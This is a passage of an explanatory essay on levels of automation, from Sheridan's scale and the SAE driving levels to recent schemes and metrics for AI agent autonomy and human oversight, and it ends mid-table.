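Baker's team knew that simply adding the grades wouldn't work. Patients with injuries of grades 4 and 3 died at a different rate from patients with grades 5 and 2, although both pairs add up to 7. The team therefore squared the grades before adding them, which gives severe injuries more weight. Squaring relabels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 without changing their order. The team chose squares as the simplest nonlinear function, but cubes would also keep the order, and Dehouche points out that they are no more complicated.

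Choosing squares or cubes affects which patient counts as worse off. A patient with one critical injury scores 25 under squares, and a patient with injuries of grades 4, 3 and 1 scores 26. Under cubes they score 125 and 92, so the order reverses. There are 55 possible combinations of three grades from 0 to 5, excluding the one with no injuries, and squares and cubes rank 84 of the 1,485 pairs of combinations in opposite orders.

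Identical treatment can also reverse which of two patients is rated worse off. Suppose one has injuries of grades 4, 4 and 0, for a score of 32, and the other has grades 5, 2 and 2, for a score of 33. If a surgeon improves each patient's worst injury by one grade, the scores become 25 and 24, so the first patient is now rated worse off. If the surgeon then improves each patient's second-worst injury by one grade, the scores become 20 and 21, and the second patient is again rated worse off. A hospital that treated the highest score first would switch from the second patient to the first and back, although both had received the same improvements.

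Patients with the same score can also face quite different risks. Grades of 4, 3 and 3 give a score of 34, and 43 per cent of the patients in that group died. Grades of 5, 3 and 0 also give 34, but 59 per cent of the patients in their group died.

Measures of spread are also misleading, because no combination of grades gives certain scores, such as 39 or 40. Patients with scores of 33 and 34 are neighbours in the ranking, and so are patients with 38 and 41. The variance is 0.5 for the first pair and 4.5 for the second, a ninefold difference that comes entirely from gaps in the numbering. Dehouche concludes that the standard deviation doesn't apply to the score, and neither does the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, which uses it.

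That conclusion is right if the correlation is supposed to show how far apart two injuries are in severity, but it is too strict if a hospital only wants to know whether these particular numbers help to predict deaths. They evidently do, since the correlation between the score and the death rate was 0.92 across twelve combinations of grades. However, cubing the grades instead of squaring them also gives 0.92, so the correlation is no reason to prefer squaring. Baker's team had gone further and suggested that their formula captured something fundamental about the body's response to injury, which the data don't support.

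A formula that combines Sheridan's levels is harder to check than one that combines injury grades. Doctors can test theirs against deaths, which everyone agrees are the outcome to avoid, but designers have no such agreed outcome for automation. A higher level may reduce delay, increase mistakes and leave the operator's workload unchanged, so a formula that fits one of these effects may fit the others badly.

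### Whether the levels even have a single order

Medians and ranks are valid only if people agree on how to order the arrangements. For many pairs of arrangements, they have no good reason to agree, because the ten levels combine several things: who narrows the options, who carries out the action, whether the person must consent, and what the person finds out.

In a partial order, some pairs can be ranked and others can't. For example, a parcel that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger. But if one parcel is long and thin and the other is short and wide, neither is bigger until someone chooses a rule, such as comparing volumes. Similarly, one arrangement of people and machines is more automated than another if the computer's role is at least as large in every respect and larger in at least one.

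That rule does not rank Brooks's nut program against level 4, because the computer does more of the work in the program but more of the choosing at level 4.

The list also specifies reports after an action only from level 7 upwards, so a designer could build a level 5 system that waits for the operator's approval but never tells her how the action turned out. In cloudy water she might approve twenty half turns without learning that the gripper had come off. At level 7 the arm would turn the nut without asking, but it would report each attempt to her. She has more authority at level 5 but knows more at level 7, so it isn't obvious which level gives her better control of the job.

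Levels 8 and 9 have a clear order only in terms of who decides whether the computer reports to the operator. At level 8 the operator decides, by asking, and at level 9 the computer decides. The levels have no clear order in how much the operator learns, because an operator at level 8 who never asks will learn less than one at level 9 whose computer reports every failure.

The ten levels are mostly in a sensible order. Going up the list, the computer's role in choosing and executing the action never shrinks, and neither does its freedom to act without consent. But the amount it tells the person rises from nothing at level 1 to a great deal in the middle, then falls to nothing at level 10. The ten levels are therefore best seen as one sequence from a much larger set of possible arrangements. Real systems often don't match any of the ten, so someone has to assign them the nearest level, and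 comparing those numbers then ranks some pairs of systems that have no natural order.

Whole systems are even harder to rank. Arm B has more automation than arm A in placing the gripper and in deciding whether to turn again, but less in adjusting the motors. Because neither arm is more automated in every respect, changing the labels could reverse the order of their averages.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) raise a related objection to ranking machines by autonomy. The first myth in their paper, *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, is that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguish at least two, self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). An undersea vehicle might be able to find its way home, avoid obstacles and repair a pipe, but do these things only when ordered. A much cruder vehicle might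 drift about with nobody in charge of it. The first is more self-sufficient and the second more self-directed, so neither can be ranked as more autonomous until someone decides how to weigh the two dimensions.

The SAE levels for cars, which run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), have raised similar doubts. According to the blog post *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, the second version of the standard added a statement that the numbering should not be taken as an ordering. The blogger, who had pressed for the change, thought it didn't go far enough. Few readers take the statement literally. If they did, the levels would be a nominal scale, like the numbers on football shirts, and even a median would mean nothing. Stayton and Stilgoe argue in Technology and Society that the numbered levels have reinforced the myth that automation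 increases linearly, and that a scheme pointing in one direction is a poor roadmap if it leaves out whether the destination is desirable.

The driving scale has a gap like the one Inagaki's team found in Sheridan's. At SAE level 3, called conditional driving automation, the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, derived the best design for that request and proved that a level 3 car with that design should not simply be called "conditional driving automation". They concluded that the definition was incomplete and that at least one important level was missing.

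The wording of a takeover request matters. A car could warn that conditions will become unsuitable in ten seconds, ask the driver to take over within ten seconds, or announce that the automation will switch off after ten seconds. If the driver has fallen asleep, the third case is more dangerous than the other two, because no one will be steering once the automation switches off.

### What any set of levels leaves out

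Christopher Miller argued in *The Risks of Discretization* (2018) that the problem is using levels at all, so adding more to fill the gaps would not solve it. Relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in many dimensions, but levels divide them into groups. People who use the levels then treat all the relationships in a group as if they were alike.

Miller used an ordinary email filter to show that a single level misrepresents what a system does and how it interacts with its users. A filter might delete known viruses silently, move probable spam to a folder that the user can check, and leave doubtful messages in the inbox with a warning. These actions would be at roughly levels 10, 8 and 4. Miller thought that rating each component separately, or even each stage of a component's work, would still hide important details. For example, a user who finds a real message in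 the spam folder can move it back, and many filters then adjust their rules. None of the ten levels describes a person correcting the computer afterwards and so changing its later decisions.

Miller accepted that categories are useful when they remove confusing detail and leave the relationships that explain what happens. Kaber (2019), summarizing the debate in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, also credits him with the view that levels can bring out some causal links between automation and human performance. Miller was replying to Kaber, an engineer who has developed levels of his own and had called for better models of how people respond to each level. Miller agreed that such models were needed but thought they had to come before the levels, because until researchers know which details matter, they can't tell which ones a set of levels can safely leave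 out.

This objection would stand even if all ten steps were equal. A temperature reading leaves out the speed and direction of every molecule in a room, yet it is enough to predict whether water will freeze there. Physicists have a theory that explains why those details don't matter for that prediction, but nobody has a comparably strong theory about people and automation.

Still, Miller's order of work is hard to follow strictly. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which details matter, and an experiment compares a small number of distinct arrangements. That comparison requires provisional categories, which levels can supply. Researchers should therefore describe each arrangement fully when they report the results, so that others can later sort the same experiments differently. Kaber reports that Miller wanted designers to pay more attention to the understanding that people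 and machines share when they negotiate who will do a task, which no level number records.

### When averaging ordinal ratings is reasonable

Many researchers would find the relabelling argument too strict. They might say that nobody thinks level 9 should be labelled 20, and that a comparison that fails only under absurd labels is good enough for practical work. Stevens himself made a similar concession about psychologists' use of averages.

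This defence depends on how uneven the steps can be before the comparison between A and B changes. Suppose that losing the veto, between levels 6 and 7, counts as two steps instead of one. Every label from 7 upwards then rises by one, so arm A's levels become 2, 2 and 10, and its mean rises from 4.33 to 4.67, the same as B's. If losing the veto counts for more than two steps, A's mean is higher than B's. Many people would weigh the veto at least that heavily. Adding Inagaki's level 6.5 and renumbering the list from 1 to 11 also makes the two means equal, so even a mild and well-motivated change is enough to remove the difference between A and B.

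By contrast, if one arm's decisions are at levels 2, 2 and 3 and another's are at 7, 8 and 8, the second has the higher mean however the levels are spaced, as long as their order is kept. When the order alone does not settle which mean is higher, an analyst can try several plausible spacings and report whether the result changes. This takes little work and is more informative than averaging without comment or refusing to average.

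The defence is strongest for ratings of a single quality. A questionnaire might ask operators how far they trust an autopilot, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "completely". The operators can see that the numbers are evenly spaced and may try to space their answers to match. Experiments can test whether they succeed. *The Level of Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Wei, Bolton and Humphrey, 2020) examines what kind of scale such ratings form.

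Evidence that trust ratings are close to evenly spaced would be a good reason to average trust ratings, but not levels of automation, because the two kinds of number are assigned differently. An operator who answers 5 on the questionnaire is judging how much trust she feels. A designer who puts a decision at level 5 is matching it to a description in which the computer acts if the person approves. That description is numbered 5 because four others come before it on the list. If the 2000 list had left out the shortlist at level 3, the same arrangement would be level 4.

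Trust is also at least roughly one thing, so we can ask whether the difference between 2 and 3 is as large as the difference between 5 and 6. To ask the same about the levels, we would first have to specify what kind of difference we mean, because one step removes options and another removes a veto.

Researchers could still show operators two pairs of arrangements at a time and ask which pair was further apart. They could turn the answers into distances only if the answers were consistent. For instance, suppose operators judged the step from 4 to 5 smaller than the step from 6 to 7, and the step from 5 to 6 smaller than the step from 7 to 8. They would then also have to judge the distance from 4 to 6 smaller than the distance from 6 to 8. If enough answers passed checks of this kind, the researchers would have an interval scale of how automated the arrangements seem to those operators, though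 pilots and divers might well produce different scales.

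## The case for keeping ordered levels

Defenders of Sheridan's levels can accept that the steps are unequal and still keep the scale, because most practical uses of it require only that the levels be in order. Governments rank classified documents in a similar way. A clerk cleared for "secret" papers may read "confidential" ones but not "top secret" ones, and nobody needs to know how much more secret one level is than another to apply that rule.

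### What an order is enough for

The simplest use of a level is as a name, which doesn't require the levels to be ordered or equally spaced. An engineer can tell a colleague that an undersea arm cuts pipes at level 6, and in those few words explain that the computer chooses each cut, announces it and goes ahead unless the operator objects. The colleague doesn't yet know how long the operator has to object, but she knows to ask.

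Setting a limit on automation requires ordered levels. The vehicle's owner might rule that no arm may cut a pipe at level 6 or above, which means a person must approve every cut. Renumbering the levels in the same order would not change which arrangements this limit forbids. The limit also covers arrangements the owner never considered, such as Inagaki's level 6.5, where the computer announces the cut but allows no objection. That level is over the limit wherever it falls between 6 and 7.

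Levels can also help investigators assign responsibility. Suppose a robot arm cuts the wrong pipe. At level 5 the operator approved the cut, so investigators would ask her why. At level 6 they would ask whether she had enough time and information to object. At level 7 she heard about the cut only afterwards, so they would question the designer and whoever chose to run the arm at that level.

A level shows who had a chance to prevent a mistake, and it is hard to assign responsibility fairly without knowing that. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* correctly notes that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". For example, an operator who must approve a proposal every few seconds may deserve little blame for approving a bad one.

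Limits and comparisons of this kind work only for arrangements that people can rank. But some pairs, such as Brooks's nut program and a level 4 system, have no natural order. One remedy is to split the work into parts and give each part its own ordered scale.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels mainly describe the third stage, because they concern who produces the options and who chooses between them.

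The collision avoidance system on airliners, known as TCAS, shows why the stages are useful. Its profile looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What the system does | What the crew does | Extent of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Queries the transponders of nearby aircraft for their altitude and works out their distance | Looks out of the window when visibility allows | High |
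| Analysing information | Estimates how soon another aircraft will come dangerously close | Checks the traffic display | High |
| Selecting an action | Gives one instruction, such as "climb" | Follows it, unless that would be unsafe | Medium, about level 4 |
| Carrying out the action | Nothing | Flies the manoeuvre by hand | Low |

Calling the whole system "level 4" would describe the third row correctly. But a single instruction from an air traffic controller's computer with much less information about the other aircraft would also be level 4, even though the crew would have far more reason to check it.

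On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, which raises the fourth row from low to high. This also affects the third row, because the aircraft now climbs if the pilot does nothing, whereas before it would have stayed on course. The stages are therefore not completely independent, so a designer who changes one has to check the others.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer would apply it to the Airbus change roughly as follows:

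1. Identify the stage to automate, in this case carrying out the action, and pick a provisional level for it.
2. Predict how that level will affect the people involved. The main concerns are mental workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The autopilot would save the crew work at a stressful moment, but they might then fly the manoeuvre badly on a day when the autopilot was off.
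3. If these effects are unacceptable, change the level and predict them again.
4. Check the design that remains for reliability and for the cost of errors. An unnecessary climb might injure passengers who are out of their seats, while a missed one could end in a collision.
5. Change the level again if necessary, and repeat the earlier checks.

Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. Someone following the Fitts list literally would first ask whether the autopilot flies the manoeuvre better than a pilot, and might never ask what happens to the pilot's skill.

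The procedure needs only an order within each stage, because the designer uses each check to decide whether to go higher, go lower or stop. It does not show how to trade one stage against another, so someone still has to decide whether better analysis is worth leaving the crew more to do by hand. Its results can also be no better than the predictions in step 2, which depend on experiments with operators.

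Profiles across the stages form a partial order, like the parcels that differ in length and width. The Airbus version of the collision system has at least as much automation as the older one at every stage, so it ranks higher. But a system with excellent sensors and no power to act can't be ranked this way against one with poor sensors and full control of the aircraft.

### Kaber and Wickens on the usefulness of levels

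Researchers argued about the future of levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making. David Kaber's article opened the issue, and the other contributors replied to it. Kaber and Wickens both defended levels but wanted to change them.

Kaber wanted each level to come with a description of its effects. For a driving system, the description would cover which tasks the driver keeps and how this affects her performance, workload and situation awareness, both on a normal trip and when something goes wrong. He worked through an example using the SAE scale for cars. EE World Online reports that he thought level 3 should involve the driver more than SAE's definition does, particularly in navigating, watching the road, monitoring the system and intervening.

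Jamieson and Skraaning, two of Kaber's critics, describe his reasons for keeping levels in their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber called levels "handy" and argued that designers should not discard them until a suitable replacement exists. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent years studying operators in realistic simulators of complex plants, rejected both reasons for keeping levels. They questioned how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly, and they thought that keeping levels until a replacement is found makes it harder to find one. Kaber expected finer detail to improve the predictions, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concepts were faulty, in which case more detail would not help. They also mentioned several airlines that had tried strict levels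 and dropped them.

Their objection weakens some uses of levels more than others. The owner who bans pipe-cutting at level 6 or above isn't predicting how well the operator will perform, so the ban would still make sense if levels predicted nothing. Kaber's descriptive levels would be wrong in that case, because they consist largely of predictions. SAE's adoption of levels supports only the modest uses, since it shows that engineers and regulators wanted shared names for driving features, and they could want those without believing that the names predict anything.

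In his 2019 review of the debate, Kaber proposed a smaller role for levels. He recommended using them at the start of a project to list feasible ways of dividing the work and make a first estimate of the results. For detailed design, he suggested combining the new descriptive levels with several methods his critics had proposed, and for testing and operation he recommended mainly those other methods. This position is easier to defend because a wrong estimate is easy to correct while the design is still on paper.

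Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model he had helped to create. He used a combined ranking called the degree of automation, which rises when a stage moves to a higher level or when automation extends to a later stage. A higher degree is predicted to make routine work easier and better, but to leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. Wickens argued that the model would be more useful to designers if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others.

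According to Kaber, Wickens wanted these changes partly because people's responses to levels change in sudden jumps instead of steadily. Jumps would be a serious problem for anyone who treats the levels as equal steps, but they are useful to someone setting a limit. If operators coped well until the computer began to choose actions and then did much worse, a designer could merge the levels before that point into one group and the rest into another, then concentrate on choosing between the two.

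### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International publishes the most widely known automation levels for whole products in its standard J3016, first issued in 2014. SAE prepared the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which lists the joint version as due for revision.

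SAE divides driving into parts and assigns each part to the driver or to the automated feature:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the feature can't cope | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, feature does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
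| 2, partial | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | Feature | Feature | Driver, when the feature asks | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | Feature | Feature | Feature | Wherever a person could drive |

Each step up adds to the driving the feature does and removes nothing, so the six levels are clearly ordered by who does what. But the steps are unequal. Moving from level 4 to level 5 could mean going from driving in one sunny city to driving on every road in the world.

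The US Department of Transportation used SAE's six levels of driving automation in its federal policy on automated vehicles. The most important boundary falls between levels 2 and 3. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* describes a chart that uses blue and green to separate features that require human supervision from those that don't. Regulators can use this boundary to decide who is driving at a given moment without knowing how far apart the levels are.

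Critics object that the levels mislead drivers. A level 2 feature may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without a mistake, which looks to the driver exactly like level 3. But at level 2 she must watch the road the whole time, and she can't tell this from the car's behaviour until the car does something wrong. The opinion article *Unsafe At Any Level* went further and called both the car designs and the deaths that followed symptoms of a failed system of levels.

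Even Kaber noted that the levels do not address safety. He described a paradox in which drivers lose practice because the car handles frequent, minor hazards, but must take over at a moment's notice in rare, severe ones. The danger is greatest if drivers lose their skills faster than engineers can automate them.

SAE can answer that the levels define roles for engineers and regulators, and that manufacturers have to explain those roles to drivers. It has also tried to clarify the definitions. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the current edition. The edition also added terms for remote support, in which someone outside the vehicle assists it. Clearer wording helps people who read the standard, but few drivers do. Many know only the number, which doesn't include a reminder to keep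 watching the road.

A second objection is that the levels leave out some safety features. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance don't count as driving automation, even though they control the car's speed and steering. They doubted that a scheme with these gaps could guide design and regulation.

The 2018 edition of SAE International's driving automation levels excludes features such as emergency braking because they act only for a moment, so the driver's role is the same before and after. It also excludes warnings, because they neither drive the car nor change what the driver has to do. A car at any level may have emergency braking, and at levels 3 to 5 SAE International treats avoiding crashes as part of the automated driving feature's function.

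This is a good answer if the levels show only who is driving, but then nobody should use them to compare safety. A level 0 car with good emergency braking may protect its passengers better than a level 2 car without it, so a buyer who compares only the levels could choose the less safe car.

### User roles for AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. Its developers can decide how much it does on its own, as engineers do with an undersea robot arm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

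One example illustrates the levels. An agent keeps the same model and tools throughout and receives one request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **Operator (level 1):** the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and offers to complete her code.
- **Collaborator (level 2):** the agent drafts a plan, which she edits, and they divide the tasks. She might give it the reading and keep the data analysis. She can take over its work at any time.
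- **Consultant (level 3):** the agent plans and does the research, and asks her which topics to explore further. She can comment or pause it, but she may have no way to take over or edit its work directly.
- **Approver (level 4):** the agent involves her only when the consequences are serious.
- **Observer (level 5):** the agent does everything, and she can do little except shut it down in an emergency.

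Only the user's role changes in the example, which shows that developers can choose an agent's level separately from its ability. The authors also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback.

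Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that other developers can assess its risks before connecting it to their own systems. These certificates would need clear levels, but the steps between levels would not have to be equal.

Their definition of a user could be a problem for anyone who wants the certificates to guarantee human oversight, because a user can be another AI agent, provided it made the original request. If a chatbot asked a medical agent for information and then checked each step of its work, the medical agent would have a low level of autonomy even though no person had seen those steps.

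### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses two scales. One rates what an agent is technically able to do, from C1 to C5, and the other sets how much it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5. Companies already make this distinction with employees when they require a fully competent engineer to get approval before acting.

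| Permission | The person's part | What the agent may do | Ability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | Carry out one small task | C1, such as recognising patterns |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions and makes decisions | Give advice | C2, such as forecasting |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out a series of steps, with approval or safeguards | C3, planning and using tools |
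| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Carry out open-ended work, including irreversible actions | C4, planning from a goal |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies | C5, running a whole operation |

Reviewers first rate the agent's ability, which sets the highest permission it could receive. An agent at C4 can have at most A4. They then consider the harm it could do, whether anyone could undo its actions and who would be accountable, and lower the permission if the risk is too high. An agent that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. The company applied the method to a data engineering agent of its own and gave it less permission than its ability would have allowed.

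Whether people can undo an action depends heavily on the job. An agent that changes code might reasonably get A3 if the system stores every earlier version, because someone can restore the old code. The same permission would be much harder to justify for an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

To apply the rule that an agent's permission can't exceed its ability, reviewers compare the two levels, just as an archivist compares a clerk's clearance with a document's classification. Both comparisons use only the order of the levels. The paper also says that another organisation might prefer a different number of levels, which suggests that the levels are not measured quantities.

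The order of the first two permissions is doubtful. At A1 an agent carries out a small task when someone calls it, but at A2 it only gives advice. An agent that deletes a file on request would therefore rank below one that only recommends deleting it. The stated reason is that control and accountability change as the scope of the work grows, and bad advice can affect a whole decision. But a company worried mainly about unwanted actions might want the opposite order.

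### Whether autonomy is a matter of degree

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject levels of autonomy for AI agents altogether, and they count the "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" among the mistakes they find in legal definitions of AI agents. They argue that a language model becomes an agent through a change of structure. On its own, the model receives a question, produces an answer and stops. In an agent, other software runs the model in a loop, so that it uses a tool, receives the result and continues from there.

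On this view, the EU's AI Act is wrong to speak of "varying levels of autonomy", and so is the US standards agency NIST when it describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous, because this wording directs attention to how advanced a model is. The authors argue that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older and smaller one has a great deal if it runs in a loop and can change a database. They want regulators to look at the instructions, permissions and surrounding code that developers control.

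They also warn that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for systems at levels 4 and 5, the rules may not cover an agent at level 3, even though it already runs in a loop and uses tools.

Osmond and Jego are right that a system either has a loop or doesn't, and that the loop makes an important difference. But agents with loops still differ in ways that matter. For example, one may stop after three steps and another after three thousand, or one may ask before every payment and another only before large ones. The five versions of Feng's research agent have the same model and tools, but the user has far more control over the first than over the fifth.

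The paper's own wording also allows for degrees. It proposes to define an agentic system partly by its "minimal human intervention", and the amount of intervention can vary. Its warning about level 3 is a good reason to set the legal limit lower, but a lower limit still requires ordered levels. A regulator could accept the paper's main point by first checking whether a system has a loop and tools, then using levels to decide how much supervision each system that has both needs.

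### Which levels software developers accept

Levels can also help researchers to find out what people want. In a July study, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked professional developers at Microsoft how much of their work they would give to AI. They adapted a five-level scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris:

1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work.
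3. The AI does the work, but the result takes effect only if the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto it.
5. The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

The researchers were most interested in two transitions. The AI starts producing the work between levels 2 and 3, and the developer's approval becomes optional between levels 3 and 4. They chose a single scale over the four stages because it gives each task one level, so they could compare tasks as different as fixing a bug and mentoring a colleague.

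The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, of which 448 remained after they removed incomplete, careless and uninformative ones. Participants wrote about where they did and didn't want AI in their work, rather than choosing a level themselves. The researchers then used a set of rules to turn these answers into 1,535 ratings of the highest level each person would accept. For example, an answer that required approval before the AI acted counted as level 3. The rules also allowed ratings between two levels, such as when a developer wanted AI to act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto.

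Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They accepted less autonomy for design, work with other people, and work they felt defined them. Developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy.

The two steps had different predictors. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. Those who identified with a task were less likely to let it make decisions, while those who found a task demanding were more likely to. Averaging the levels that developers accepted would have hidden this difference. Choudhuri and colleagues instead report the odds of crossing a step, which requires the levels to be in order but assumes nothing about the distance between them.

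The results suggest that the scale combines at least two things, doing the work and deciding about it, which developers care about for different reasons. The four-stage model separates these, but the researchers lost that distinction by using one number per task. The sample was also limited, since all the participants worked for one company that strongly encourages AI, and most were men in North America. Uninformative written answers alone led the researchers to exclude 412 people, about a third of those who responded, and people who write fuller answers may have stronger views. The developers also described what they would accept, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is close.

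### From one decision to a whole system

Sheridan and Verplank used a level to describe one decision, but a label on an agent or a car has to cover many. Suppose an agent books a trip. It makes 200 decisions on its own about which flights to look up, and these are at level 7 or above on Sheridan's scale. It shows the user three hotels and lets her choose and reserve one, which is level 3. It buys the plane ticket only after she approves the price, which is level 5.

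The agent's label depends on how someone combines these decisions. Its most common decision and its highest-level decision are both at level 7 or above, but its most expensive one is at level 5. On Feng's scale, the user would probably be an approver, at level 4 of 5, because the agent mostly works alone and involves her when money is at stake. Each label accurately describes part of the agent's behavior, but a person who saw only the number couldn't tell which part.

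The same arrangement also has different numbers on different scales. An agent that must get approval before it acts is at level 5 on Sheridan's scale and level 3 on the one used at Microsoft. In the ExxonMobil scheme, it would normally have permission A3.

A label for a whole system works best when the question behind it has one answer. SAE comes close to this by labelling each driving feature separately, along with the conditions in which it works, and by asking who has to watch the road. While the feature is on, the answer is the same for all steering and braking.

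A rule for the travel agent has to name the decision it covers. If a company's rule is "no payments above level 5", the agent is allowed, because the user approves every payment. The rule "no agents above level 5" would ban it for looking up flights without approval. If the developers later let the agent cancel bookings without asking, its label would stay the same if the user still counts as an approver, as she may because she approves the payments.

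## The case for measuring autonomy as a quantity

If the travel agent could cancel bookings without asking, a count of the decisions it makes alone would rise even if its label stayed the same. Some researchers therefore measure autonomy in units such as decisions, minutes or miles.

A company may want to know how quickly its agents are becoming more independent, or how much review time it would save by letting them run for longer. Answering these questions means calculating differences, averages and ratios, which requires a scale with equal steps and usually a true zero.

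### The share of decisions that must pass a person

Suppose an agent that designs molecules makes 240 consequential decisions during a project, and 12 of them, or 5 per cent, have to wait for a chemist's approval. If the developers remove six of those approvals, the share falls to 2.5 per cent. A share has a true zero and no arbitrary unit, so it is meaningful to say that the agent now waits half as often.

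In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the mandatory human-intervention rate. An approval is mandatory if ordinary work can't continue without it. If a chemist must check each protocol before an instrument runs, those checks add to the count, but setting the initial constraints, watching the agent or pressing an emergency stop doesn't.

The same paper also sorts agents into four levels. An agent reaches level 3 only if it can design, run and learn from a physical experiment with no mandatory approval along the way. A single required check keeps it below that level, which is why AutoLabs, a system that writes laboratory protocols, doesn't qualify. By contrast, one check among 240 decisions would raise the rate only from zero to 0.4 per cent. The level is better for finding out whether an agent needs a person at all, and the rate is better for finding out how often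 it does.

The rate's weakness is that it depends on what the developers count as a consequential decision. If they start to include every database search, 240 decisions might become 2,400, and the rate would fall to 0.5 per cent although the chemist still approves the same 12 decisions. The rate also ignores which decisions she approves. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on the kinds of action involved.

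People may not agree on those kinds. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers read the code of ten agent applications and sort each one into ordered categories of autonomy. Overall agreement was 0.64, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on what actions an application could take was only 0.30. Anyone who counts consequential actions has to make similar judgements.

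If a reviewer approves a proposal without reading it, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert proposals that contain serious errors, block them from taking effect, and see whether the reviewers notice.

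Other formulas count the times a person actually steps in, whether or not the workflow requires it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives two: the share of tasks with any intervention, and the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Suppose two agents each perform 20 tasks of 100 steps and need 12 interventions. The first needs all 12 during one task, while the second needs one in each of 12 tasks. The share of tasks with an intervention is 5 per cent for the first agent and 60 per cent for the second, but the rate per step is 0.6 per cent for both.

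*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a time-based rate for robots, the fraction of time steps during which the robot has stopped or is requesting help. This rate depends heavily on how uncertain the robot must be before it asks. A robot that never stops or asks for help has a rate of zero even if it fails every task, so the paper recommends reporting success rates as well.

### How long a robot can be left alone

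An operator in charge of several robots may care more about how long she can leave them unattended than about how often she has to step in. Feng and colleagues note that roboticists commonly define autonomy as the ability to work for a long period without an operator.

Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* represents this with a "neglect curve", which plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. A robot that the operator steers with a joystick can be very effective, but it fails almost as soon as she turns away. A fully autonomous robot has a lower peak effectiveness but maintains it indefinitely. A robot that follows waypoints falls between the two, and its effectiveness declines gradually.

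Crandall and Goodrich compared neglect to signal delay. An operator who turns from one robot to another delays the first robot's control loop, much as distance delays control of an undersea arm, except that she chooses the delay. Methods for coping with slow signals should therefore also help with neglected robots. Crandall and Goodrich wanted designers to push the curve's "knee", the point where effectiveness begins to drop sharply, as far to the right as possible.

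Neglect time, which can be read from the curve, is the longest period for which effectiveness stays above a chosen minimum. It is a duration, so it is on a ratio scale and can be used in arithmetic. If each robot needs one minute of attention and can then work alone for four, one operator can look after five robots in rotation. If engineers extend the four minutes to nine, she can look after ten. Her employer could not calculate how many operators to hire just from knowing that the robots had moved from level 6 to level 7.

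But the result depends on the chosen minimum. Suppose effectiveness runs from 0 to 100 and the three robots behave as follows:

| Robot | Effectiveness | Neglect time if the minimum is 50 | Neglect time if the minimum is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
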